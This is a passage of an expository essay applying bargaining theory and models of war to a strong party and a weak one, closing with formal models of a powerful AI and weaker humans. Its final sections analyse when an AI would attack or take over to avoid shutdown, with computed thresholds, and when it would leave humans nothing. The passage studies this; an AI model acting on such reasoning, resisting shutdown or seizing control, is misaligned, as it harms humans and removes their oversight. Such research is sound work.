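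A button that only destroys value has no effect because it lowers the joint total and the weak party's payoff equally, and the rule subtracts one from the other. If the strong party could destroy 20 of the weak party's units without losing any of its own while the two worked together, the joint total would fall to 90 and the weak party's payoff to 5, so the difference would still be 85. Diffractor proves that such buttons, however powerful, change nothing in games with any number of players. A strong party that enjoys burning also gains nothing, because the 81 it gets from burning is less than 85.

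But Diffractor admits that the result covers only unconditional destruction. A party can still gain from a threat to destroy value only if the other party responds in certain ways. Suppose the weak party can hand over 15, and the strong party can adopt the policy "hand over 15 or I burn everything". If the weak party works and pays, it keeps 10 of the 110, so the strong party's extractable surplus rises from 85 to 100. The settlement moves to 92.5 for the strong party and 17.5 for the weak party.

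Diffractor still considers this a great improvement, because the reward depends on what the threatener gains, not on how much the victim suffers. But in the running example, a large enough demand cancels the improvement. With a demand for 20, the ROSE value is 95 and 15, which is slightly worse for the weak party than the coco value.

The rule can also give the weak party nothing for its work. If all of the extra 10 first reaches the strong party, the ROSE value gives the strong party 90 and the weak party 20. This happens because no player ever gets more than the most it could get without side payments, a feature that puzzled Diffractor himself. One reader gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away. Under the ROSE value, a customer who badly wants the loaf pays the baker one cent.

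### Refusing unfair offers often enough

Even if a weak party cannot choose the rule, it can choose how to respond to offers. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a policy for this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose Alice proposes to keep $60 of $100, and Bob thinks an equal split is fair. If Bob always accepts, Alice can gain by asking for more. If he always refuses, they lose the whole sum whenever they honestly disagree about fairness. Bob can instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than the $50 she would get from an equal split, so she gains nothing by asking for $60, and Bob still expects about $33.

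Yudkowsky's own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma over four rounds. In each round, two agents get 3 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, so they total 12 each with full cooperation and 8 each with none. Suppose the first agent thinks that 12 each is fair, while the second thinks that it should get 13 and the first should get 11. They might end up with 10 for the first agent and 11 for the second. Each would have done better by accepting the other's idea of fairness, but both still get more than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* turns this idea into a formal model in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not regard as exploitation.

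The parties lose more under this policy when they disagree widely about what is fair. If the strong party demands 9 of the 10 extra units and the weak party thinks 5 is fair, the policy lets the weak party accept no more than about 56 percent of the time, and they lose all 10 units the rest of the time. The weak party could change its idea of fairness after a few failed negotiations, but that would give the strong party a reason to make negotiations fail.

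Threats make it harder to sustain a policy of refusing often enough to make demands unprofitable. Suppose the strong party has bound itself to burn the weak party's 20 units unless it gets 15 of them, and would lose 2 units of its own by burning them. If the weak party gives in with probability p, the strong party's expected gain is 15p − 2(1 − p). This is negative only if p is below 2/17, so the weak party has to refuse more than 88 percent of the time. If the strong party makes the demand anyway, the weak party keeps less than 1 unit on average, compared with 5 if it always gave in.

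The policy is therefore useful to the weak party only if the strong party knows about it beforehand, believes it and makes no demand. The weak party also has to refuse more often when the strong party loses less from a refusal. It could pay nearly half the time if the strong party lost 15 by burning, but never if the strong party lost nothing. A dominant agent loses little in a conflict, so the policy requires the most refusals against it.

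### Gauthier's argument from compliance

Social contract theories also need to specify where the parties stand if they make no agreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "no agreement position". Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejected two earlier versions of this position. The economist James Buchanan had used the outcome that people would reach without cooperating, and Harsanyi had used the outcome of their threats. Gauthier argued that the starting point must exclude any advantage a person gains by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso and took it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke.

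This condition excludes seizure as well as burning, but it does not always protect present holdings. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that Gauthier judges whether I have made you worse off by comparing your situation with what you could expect in my absence. Gauthier therefore uses the no-interaction baseline. Suppose again that 6 of the weak party's 20 units come from using the strong party's road. On a simple reading of the proviso, the strong party could take back the 6, because the weak party would still have the 14 it would have had alone. The fallback would then be 86 for the strong party and 14 for the weak party, and an equal split of the gains would give them 91 and 19.

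The proviso also lets people make others worse off when this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A strong party that would have held all 100 units alone might use this exception to justify taking the 20.

Gauthier argues that a self-interested strong party would accept the proviso because agreements based on coercion are unstable. Suppose a master forces someone to work by beating them, then offers to stop if they work voluntarily. Both would be better off than if the beatings continued. But the worker agreed only to escape the beatings, and has no reason to keep working once they stop. Gauthier thought rational people would be disposed to comply only with agreements that are reasonably fair, measured from a starting point without coercion, and he called this disposition narrow compliance. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, amended the definition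 to solve a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found.

The argument is persuasive when the strong party wants ongoing work from a weaker party that it cannot easily supervise, and when it actually gives up its ability to coerce. If it can still coerce, the weaker party still has a reason to comply. The weaker party could resolve never to accept coerced terms, but the strong party could also resolve to insist on them, and the result might then depend on who commits first.

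In the running case, if the weak party refuses to comply with unfair terms, the strong party loses only its share of the 10 units created by joint work, which is 5 under the boundary-based default. It expects to gain 17 from seizure, so it would still attack unless joint work created more than 34 units. If the weak party had nothing to contribute, the strong party would have no reason, on Gauthier's argument, to accept the proviso.

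### When seizure is the best reply

Diffractor's rules do not fully protect the weak party either once the strong party can seize the 20. Under the equilibrium fallback, the strong party attacks if there is no deal, because that is its best reply. The fallback is therefore 97 for the strong party and 0 for the weak party, and the settlement is 103.5 and 6.5, the same as in Nash's game with threats. The rule removes the reward for burning only because the strong party would not want to burn without a deal, and that reasoning does not extend to seizing, which it would want to do.

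The ROSE value gives the weak party more. If the strong party attacks, the joint total is 97 and the weak party gets nothing, so the strong party's extractable surplus is 97. If the weak party offers to work, the joint total could be 110, but the strong party could get 97 by attacking instead, so the weak party's extractable surplus is 13. The strong party gets half the joint total of 110, which is 55, plus half the difference between the two surpluses, which is 42. The ROSE value is therefore 97 for the strong party and 13 for the weak party, the same settlement as in the model where the strong party can leave the talks to attack.

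The table gives the settlement when the strong party can only burn and when it can only seize. Under the ROSE value, the burning case has no demand attached. The last column shows how large the strong party's own losses in an attack would have to be before the rule returned the settlement to 85 and 25.

| Rule | Burning only | Seizure only, at a cost of 2 | Cost at which 85 and 25 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
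| Coco value | 94 and 16 | 103.5 and 6.5 | 39 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 85 and 25 | 103.5 and 6.5 | 19 |
| ROSE value | 85 and 25 | 97 and 13 | 14 |

The weak party cannot get past this limit by refusing unfair offers. After any refusal, the strong party can attack and expect 97, so no pattern of refusals can push its expected payoff below that. Suppose the weak party considers it fair for the strong party to get 85 and for itself to get 25. If it refused every offer, the strong party could still expect 12 units more than its fair amount, while the weak party's expected payoff would be 0.

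Ignoring threats can even hurt the weak party. In Nash's game, its threat to destroy its 20 units if attacked raised its share to 15.5. Once an attack has begun, though, destroying the units would leave it with −1 instead of an expected 0. If a fallback may include only acts that a party would want to carry out at the time, this threat does not count and the weak party's share goes back to 6.5.

The weak party does better here under the ROSE value because the rule does not exclude conditional threats. If the weak party can adopt a policy of destroying its holdings when attacked, the strong party does best by working with it for 85, since an attack would bring only 78. The weak party's extractable surplus rises from 13 to 25, and the settlement moves to 91 for the strong party and 19 for the weak party. The rule's failure to exclude threats lets the strong party profit from a demand backed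 by burning, but it also lets the weak party deter seizure.

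## Models of costly conflict and what the weak party can keep

So far the weak party has had something to offer, because the two parties could create 10 extra units by working together. Political scientists who study war usually start from a harder case, in which both sides want something that already exists and cooperation adds nothing to it. The strong party still has a reason to settle, because it would lose something by fighting. But the settlement may leave the weak party with far less than it held before.

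### Why costly fighting leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders go to war when they know it will bring losses. He thought the common answer, that one side expects to gain more than it loses, was incomplete, because if both sides can foresee roughly how a war would turn out, they can agree to a similar division without fighting and share what they would have lost.

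The proof starts with two states, A and B, that dispute a territory of size 1. In a war, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, measured in the same units as the territory.

1. A expects p − a from war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that.
2. B expects 1 − p − b from war, so it prefers any settlement in which A's share is below p + b.
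3. Because both costs are positive, p − a is below p + b. Both states prefer every division between those two points to war.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of the war, a + b. In his example, two people can split $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any peaceful split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

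The result depends on three assumptions. Each side must have a true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. And the sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thought that money or concessions on other issues could make almost any dispute divisible, and he mentions Mafia families that avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

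### What the weak party keeps

In the running case, we can leave out the joint work and suppose that only the weak party's 20 units are at stake. An attack is still worth 17 to the strong party, so it will accept no less than that, and the weak party can keep at most 3. The weak party still expects 0 from a war, so it would rather keep anything above 0 than fight, and the bargaining range runs from 0 to 3. The weak party keeps almost nothing if the strong party can make a final offer, and almost 3 if it can make one itself.

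The absence of war therefore doesn't show that boundaries are respected. Slantchev (2014) shows in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that when an existing border lies outside the bargaining range, the side that would gain from war can get it moved without fighting. The weak party's 20 units lie far outside the range, so it hands over at least 17 of them without a war.

The weak party keeps all 20 units only if an attack would cost the strong party at least 19, so that the strong party gains nothing by attacking. With joint work, a cost of 14 was enough when force was an outside option, because attacking also meant giving up the strong party's 5 units from cooperation.

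More generally, if the strong party wins with probability p and loses c by fighting, the weak party can keep at most 20(1 − p) + c. The table shows how the range changes, with the weak party's cost fixed at 1.

| Strong party's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | What the weak party keeps | Cost at which it keeps all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 9 to 12 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 to 7 | 15 |
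| 0.95 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0 to 2.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

As the strong party's victory becomes certain, the weak party can keep no more than the strong party would spend on defeating it. Slantchev points out that even a side that is sure to lose has this much bargaining power. As that amount also falls to zero, so does what the weak party can keep. The weak party's own losses never raise that limit, because the strong party does not bear them. They only make the weak party willing to accept less.

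The weak party does somewhat better if a war also puts the strong party's 80 units at risk. If the winner takes all 100, the weak party expects 4 from a war and can keep between 4 and 7. In that case, it keeps its full 20 if an attack costs the strong party at least 15.

Peace can also have costs, which the basic model leaves out. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes states that fight because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose the strong party must watch the weak one as long as peace lasts, but not after a war. If the watching costs more than 3 units in total, the strong party does better by attacking than it would even if the weak one surrendered all 20, and the bargaining range disappears.

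### Why the parties may fight anyway

The parties might miss the bargaining range because they know different things. Suppose the weak party's defences hold either one time in twenty, as before, or four times in ten, and only the weak party knows which. With good defences, it expects 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7 from a war. The strong party could avoid war by leaving it 7 and taking 13, or it could demand all 20. A badly defended party gives in to that demand, while a well-defended one fights, and the strong party then expects 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10. Demanding everything therefore gives the strong party more than 13 on average if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the defences are bad.

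A party cannot show that it is well defended just by saying so, because a badly defended party would make the same claim. Fearon analysed a game in which one side makes a final demand without knowing how costly the other would find a war. He proved that announcements by the other side beforehand change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not simply tell Russia how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would also have made winning harder.

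Whether bargaining can prevent war depends on what the parties are unsure about. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that a mediator can prevent it if the parties know the odds of victory and are unsure only how much each minds fighting. The mediator proposes a division in proportion to military strength, which everyone prefers to war. In the running case, this would leave the weak party with 1 unit. If the parties are unsure about military strength itself, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a party will claim to be strong whenever that gets it more, unless the claim carries a risk of war.

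Another reason is that attacking first may improve a side's odds. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the strong party wins the 20 units with probability 0.95 if it strikes first and 0.75 if the weak party does. The strong party needs at least 17 units to stay peaceful, and the weak party now needs 0.25 × 20 − 1 = 4. No division of the 20 units would keep both peaceful, because together they need 21.

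Repeated dealings would not help the gunslingers, since a dead victim cannot retaliate in the next round. But Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself. He found no evidence that European leaders thought war was inevitable for this reason even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first. He thought such advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range and so make other obstacles to peace more dangerous.

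### Promises by a party that is growing stronger

Wars also happen between sides that know a lot about each other. Powell points out that in the standard models, a side with full information always prefers to appease its enemy, however much it has to concede. Britain in 1939 does not fit these models, because the more it learned about Hitler's aims, the more convinced it became that it could not satisfy him. Powell therefore tries to explain some wars by promises that nobody can enforce.

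Fearon gave the main example. Suppose two parties share 100 units a year, and this year they are evenly matched. From next year on, one of them would win a war with probability 0.95. A war permanently destroys a tenth of the yearly total and gives the rest to the winner.

- If the declining party attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 90 = 45 units a year.
- If it waits, the rising party can insist on 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 units a year from next year, which leaves the declining party at most 14.5.
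- The most the rising party can offer in return for peace is all 100 units this year.

If the declining party values each year at 90 percent of the year before, attacking now is worth 450 units to it, while the best peace it can count on is worth 230.5, so it attacks. Both parties would do better by sharing equally forever, since each would get 50 a year instead of an expected 45. The rising party would willingly promise this now, but the declining party knows that the rising party could get 85.5 next year by breaking the promise.

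In Fearon's account, the declining party fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. A change in the balance of power is enough to give the rising party a reason to revise the terms. Suspicion about the other side's character plays no part, since both parties in the model understand each other's motives perfectly.

Powell found a general condition that explains this result and also covers first strikes and disputes over land of military value. If the parties are patient enough, they fight when the rising party's chance of winning increases in one period by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the total that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the total, an increase of about 11 percentage points is enough. The sudden 45-point increase in the example would lead to war unless fighting destroyed at least 31 percent of the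 total.

A rising party can therefore have a reason to limit its own power. Fearon notes that it may avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. He interprets an old practice in European diplomacy this way, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too. This works only when the parties can transfer or limit whatever makes the rising one strong. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use that power in the Balkans.

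Slowing the change would also prevent this kind of war, but it would not protect the weaker party's holdings. If the odds rose by 10 points a year, the declining party would have no sudden loss to pre-empt. It would accept slightly worse terms each year, and after five years it would still have at most 14.5 units.

The commitment problem gives a party a reason to act before its rival becomes dominant. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied this kind of bargaining model to AI. In the running case, the weak party expects to gain nothing from a war, so it is already too late for it to gain by acting early.

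### Repeated small demands

Suppose the weak party gives up 17 units and keeps 3, the most that the bargaining range allows. If the strong party can attack again with the same odds and costs, an attack is still worth 0.95 × 3 − 2 = 0.85 units to it, so it can make another demand. Attacking stops being worthwhile only when the weak party has about 2.1 units left. Keeping 3 units therefore assumes that the strong party can bind itself to a single settlement.

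The same difficulty affects things that the parties cannot divide, such as a person's life. They could draw lots, giving the weak party up to a 15 percent chance of keeping all 20 units. Before the draw, both would prefer this to war. But if the strong party lost the draw, attacking would still be worth 17 units to it, so it would have no reason to accept the result. This is why Powell argues that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems.

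Concessions can also make the next demand harder to resist. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

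*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a later paper (Fearon 1996), studies this problem in detail. In each period, one state announces a new division of territory, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The odds of victory depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period. The state making demands takes just enough each time to leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting. As long as small transfers of territory have only small effects on the odds, the states never fight.

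How much the weak party keeps depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose the strong party holds 80 of 100 units of territory, each unit yields a benefit of 1 every year, and a war would reduce the weak party's benefit by 1, once. Both parties value each year at 90 percent of the year before. If a party's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the strong party takes 0.01 units a year, and the weak party loses everything after 2,000 years.

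Suppose that the odds are still even when holdings are equal, but each additional percentage point of territory raises the chance of winning by 1.5 points. With 80 units, the strong party wins with probability 0.95, as in the running case. The weak party's holdings fall from 20 to about 19.0 after one year, 17.9 after two and 16.8 after three. In the fourth year they drop to 1.4, because the strong party has become almost certain to win, and in the fifth year they reach zero.

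If each extra unit of territory adds only half a percentage point to the chance of winning, the result reverses. A party with 20 units would win a war 35 percent of the time, so it would rather fight than live with 20. The larger party has to make concessions, and the division moves towards almost equal shares. Fearon calls this defence dominance and finds that it leads to a stable balance from nearly any starting point. It protects a party with little territory only because that party still has a substantial chance of winning a war.

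War can break out when gaining a small piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would sharply raise a state's odds of winning. In Fearon's model, even a small jump in those odds can lead very patient states to fight. Powell traces this to the assumption that war has a fixed, one-time cost, which becomes trivial when states care a lot about the distant future. If war instead permanently destroys a tenth of the benefits, the jump must be at least 11 percentage points to make fighting certain.

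A boundary-based default that starts from present holdings offers little protection against successive demands, because each accepted demand changes what the parties hold and therefore the default for the next negotiation.

### Taking without cost

As the cost of fighting falls to zero and the strong party's victory becomes certain, the bargaining range leaves the weak party nothing. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) assume these conditions and show how weak agents might still keep something. They rank the agents in a society by strength. Everybody knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one at no cost.

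An equilibrium in this jungle is an allocation in which nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent. To find one, we let the strongest agent take its favorite combination of goods, then let the next strongest choose from what remains, and so on. If there are as many houses as agents and each agent can use only one, even the weakest gets a house, though it may be the one nobody else wanted.

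In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the weak keep something because the strong can consume only so much. They acknowledge that without such limits the strongest agent would get everything. In the running case, a strong party that could use at most 90 units would take 10 and leave the weak party 10. The weak party would keep all 20 only if the strong party could use no more than the 80 it already has, or did not want the things that make up the 20.

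Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limits by pointing out that people can physically consume only a finite amount. They agree that people may want unlimited wealth for influence or status, but leave those motives out of their model, as standard market models do. A strong agent that could use every additional unit to pursue its aims would leave nothing behind. The limits could instead describe how much an agent can guard, but some of the efficiency results would then fail, because the strong might be unable to hold goods they could still enjoy.

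Under standard assumptions about preferences, the jungle has only one equilibrium, and it is efficient. Nobody can gain unless someone else loses, because each agent has already taken the best of what the stronger ones left. Economists often praise markets for this property, and Rubinstein explains in his closing comments that the model is partly meant to expose what such praise leaves out. An outcome can be efficient even if the strong party takes all 20 of the weak party's units.

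The efficiency result is also less secure when agents produce things. Piccione describes a strong agent that can satisfy its needs in several ways, each using different inputs. If it does not care about the weaker agent, it may choose a method that uses up what the weaker agent needs, even when another method would serve it just as well. In this case, very slight concern for the weaker agent would make a large difference.

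Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in their textbook chapter *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, say that strength in the model can mean rank, seniority or the ability to persuade, as well as physical force. But in the original model, weak agents cannot combine against a strong one, even though combining is often their best protection.

James Jordan's pillage games (2006) allow for such alliances. Baliga and Sjöström describe the version in which wealth is power and war costs nothing. With only two parties, the richer one can take everything, so both are safe only if their holdings are exactly equal. A third party can change this. Suppose three parties hold 50, 25 and 25. The largest could defeat either of the others alone, which would give it 75 and let it take the rest. If the smaller ones foresee this, each has a reason to defend the other, and together they match the largest. But if one party holds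 80, the others have only 20 between them, and no alliance they form could match it.

In these models, the strong party leaves something alone because it has no use for it or cannot overcome its defenders. Abhinay Muthoo's 2004 work on the origins of property rights raises the question of how such restraint could become a right without an authority to enforce it.

### The paradox of power

The models so far take each party's strength as given, or let it depend on territory. But a party can also choose how much of its resources to put into fighting. Jack Hirshleifer (1991) coined the term "paradox of power" for the tendency of poorer sides to devote a larger share of their resources to fighting, and so to do better than their wealth would suggest. Experimenters have since tested this prediction.

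Fearon's 1996 paper describes Hirshleifer's models. Each party divides its resources between production and arms, and the parties' relative arms determine how they divide their combined output. In a simple version, each unit put into production yields one unit of output, and each party's share of the output equals its share of the arms.

When a party moves a unit from production to arms, total output falls by one unit, but the party loses only its own share of that unit. A party that expects a small share therefore gives up little by arming. In the running case, the weak party puts all 20 of its units into arms. The strong party's best response is to put about 25 units into arms and produce with the other 55. The strong party then has 55 percent of the arms, so it gets 55 percent of the output, or 30.6 units. The weak party gets 24.7, more than the 20 it started with.

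This depends on arms having only a moderate effect on the division. If the shares are instead proportional to the cube of each party's arms, the strong party puts 31 units into arms and the weak party gets only 10.3. Fearon notes that if arms are decisive enough, Hirshleifer's model has no stable outcome with two parties, because each would want to put everything into arms, leaving nothing to divide.

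The weak party also does badly if its rival is much better at turning resources into force. Suppose each unit the strong party spends on arms counts for 20 of the weak party's, and shares are again proportional to arms. The strong party then spends 8 units on arms and produces 72. It keeps 64 of those and the weak party gets 8, even though the weak party still puts everything it has into fighting.

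Both parties would be better off with the boundary-based default in this last case, since the strong party would have 80 instead of 64 and the weak party 20 instead of 8. But they would need some way to hold each other to it. If the weak party put all its resources into production, the strong party could take the entire output with a token force.

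## Formal models of a stronger AI and weaker humans

Political scientists developed the bargaining model of war to explain conflicts between states, which can usually judge each other's strength roughly and seldom grow much stronger suddenly. Several recent works use similar models to study AI systems and humans. Most find that both sides could do better in peace than in conflict. They also identify conditions under which a strong AI would have no reason to leave humans what they have.

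### Why an AI and humans might miss a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He accepts Fearon's result that a deal is possible because fighting harms both sides. But he argues that disagreement about who would win and distrust of each other's promises are especially likely to prevent a deal between AI and humanity.

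Suppose 100 units are at stake, and a war would destroy 20 of them and give the winner the rest. If each side thinks it would win with probability 0.7, each expects to get 56 units from a war. Together they would need at least 112 units to accept peace, so no division of the 100 satisfies both.

Goldstein gives many reasons why an AI's odds of winning a war against humans would be hard to estimate. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of victory, and nobody has fought such a war. Biological weapons may not harm software, and developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue their goals. This uncertainty would not prevent a deal if both sides made the same estimate. Goldstein doubts that they would, because they may analyse evidence differently and each has a motive to bluff. People who see AI systems as docile tools may also treat their own victory as certain.

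The balance of power might also change quickly. AI systems become more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may increasingly improve themselves. By Powell's condition, if war destroys a fifth of the total, patient parties fight when the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. Some obvious concessions would also shift the balance. Letting an AI improve itself will make it stronger in the next negotiation, and accepting an off-switch will make it weaker.

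Goldstein's last argument is relevant to boundaries. Schelling observed that states at war often limit the fighting by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both respect the limits and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side respects them, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side expects to do better by respecting the limits only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

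Familiar boundaries help each side expect restraint from the other, but an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to match those it is supposed to spare. Its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such boundaries, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by separating civilian AI systems from military ones. Critch's proposal requires boundaries that both sides can see, so somebody might have to create them before it could apply here.

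These arguments concern parties of comparable strength. Goldstein says that strategic models of conflict do not apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as they do not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side's losses from conflict become too small to matter.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could give both sides a reason to keep the peace. At present, an AI system is its developer's property. If it pursues goals of its own, the company has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a strong incentive to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack by either side aims to disempower the other permanently, because a smaller attack would invite a devastating reply. They give the following payoffs, with the AI's first:

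| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Humans and the AI each get a higher payoff from attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if they left each other alone. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does not change this, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

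The peaceful outcome in this table looks much like a boundary-based default, and the law might try to secure it by giving AI systems a right not to be shut down or altered. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this would work. In their model of such rights, humans can still exploit the AI by making it work mostly for human goals. The AI obeys because it gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 from conflict, while humans get 3500 and 1000 respectively. But if humans left the AI alone, it could get 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by keeping the peace, so human safety would depend on continued exploitation.

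This arrangement is also fragile, because the AI would attack if obedience brought it less than 1000. Humans also cannot credibly promise to keep honouring the AI's rights as its capabilities improve.

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. A contract between humans and an AI not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each trade benefits both sides, so the prospect of many future trades could be worth more than an attack. The AI would also have something to lose, and legal penalties could therefore start to deter it.

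In the running example, the strong party earns 5 units from each round of joint work and can expect a profit of 17 from an attack. Four more rounds would earn it 20 units, more than the attack, provided the conditions for lasting cooperation in repeated dealings hold. Property rights would then serve as boundaries, and trade would give the strong party a reason to respect them.

The proposal covers AI systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein set aside those that could reliably overpower humanity. Such systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking. They think that some systems far more capable than humans might still find human work worth buying.

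### Taking over to avoid a shutdown

An AI might also attack to avoid being shut down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period it runs and faces a fixed chance each period that humans will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead take over, which brings a one-time loss but permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

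The decision depends heavily on how much the AI values the future. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1 percent per period and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, meaning it values a reward one period from now at 99 percent of the same reward today.

1. If it never takes over, a reward one period from now is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 to it, because it may not survive to collect it. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25.
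2. If it takes over now, it forgoes this period's reward but collects every later one. That stream is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus the cost of the takeover.
3. Taking over is therefore better if it costs less than about 48.75 periods' reward.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 3.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take over even if doing so involved no loss, despite facing a 50 percent risk of shutdown in every period.

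Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded with probability 0.95, as in the running case, and failure meant a shutdown, the threshold would fall from 48.75 to about 43.8. With its cost set to zero, a takeover would be worthwhile whenever its chance of success was above roughly 51 percent. The assumption therefore matters little for a dominant agent but a great deal for a weaker one.

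The AI in this model gains none of the humans' resources by taking over. If it faced no risk of shutdown, cooperating would be worth 100 to it and a takeover at most 99, so it would have no reason to attack. Humans could therefore remove its motive by respecting its boundaries. But an AI this patient would need a very reliable guarantee against shutdown, because a takeover worth 99 becomes the better option once the risk of shutdown exceeds about 1 in 10,000 per period.

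Saklakov then lets humans respond, and concludes that if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans will anticipate the danger and shut it down first. He keeps the risk of shutdown fixed even when humans have decided to trust the AI. If trust reduced that risk to zero, the AI would prefer to cooperate, and peace would be an equilibrium. His conclusion therefore applies best when humans cannot commit to leaving the AI running. An AI that also wanted the weak party's 20 units would still have a reason to attack, even if humans firmly promised not to shut it down.

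### Comparing the bargain with life before AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what a peaceful bargain would leave for humans, and when a relationship is mutualistic, meaning that both sides are better off than they would be without each other. For humans, he uses their situation before AI existed as the no-interaction baseline. Humans can fall below this baseline without a war, because bargaining protects only what a party would get if talks failed.

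His model has one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

- The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach the same payoff with a share of only 1/s. If s is 5, they need a share of 0.2.
- The AI's output, measured by its own goal, is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. It produces this much only if humans get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise, its output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. An AI with θ = 0 depends on humans completely, and one with θ = 1 does not need them at all.
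- The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its output plus α times the human payoff, where α is its alignment. Mohseni calls this weight on the human payoff care, and makes no claim about what the AI feels.

If talks fail, humans lose some fraction of the payoff they had before AI, and the AI may lose some fraction of its full output. The agreement follows the Nash bargaining solution, adjusted for unequal bargaining power.

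The share of 0.2 is not a boundary-based default, even though it matches the weak party's 20 units in the running case. Humans held all the resources before AI, so they could lose four fifths of them and still be as well off as before by this measure. A boundary-based default that starts from present holdings would protect much more.

### Dependence and imposed costs

Suppose the AI gives no weight to the human payoff. If its independence is 0.7, it can produce 70 percent of its full output alone. By giving humans 20 percent of the resources, it can keep the rest and produce 80 percent, so both sides can gain. If its independence is 0.9, it can produce 90 percent alone and would refuse to give up 20 percent of the resources.

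In general, exchange can keep both sides above their baselines only if θ is less than 1 − m, where m is the larger of the share that gives humans their pre-AI payoff and the share that sustains their work. The AI's capability does not affect this condition because it raises output with and without human help by the same factor. An extremely capable AI might therefore still concede a share of 0.2 if it needed humans enough.

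Humans also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI in a conflict. With human productivity at 5, an AI with an independence of 0.9 concedes 0.2 only if its losses from conflict would exceed 0.1 of its full output. A fully independent AI concedes the same amount only if they would exceed 0.2. This agrees with the models that include losses from conflict, in which a strong party that is certain to win leaves the weak party its 20 units only if it would lose at least 20 by attacking.

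The leverage humans get from being able to destroy an AI's output shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. If humans can destroy 3 units, they threaten 30 percent of the output of an AI that can produce 10 units, but only 3 percent if it can produce 100. An arrangement that rests only on this threat is also not mutualistic, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

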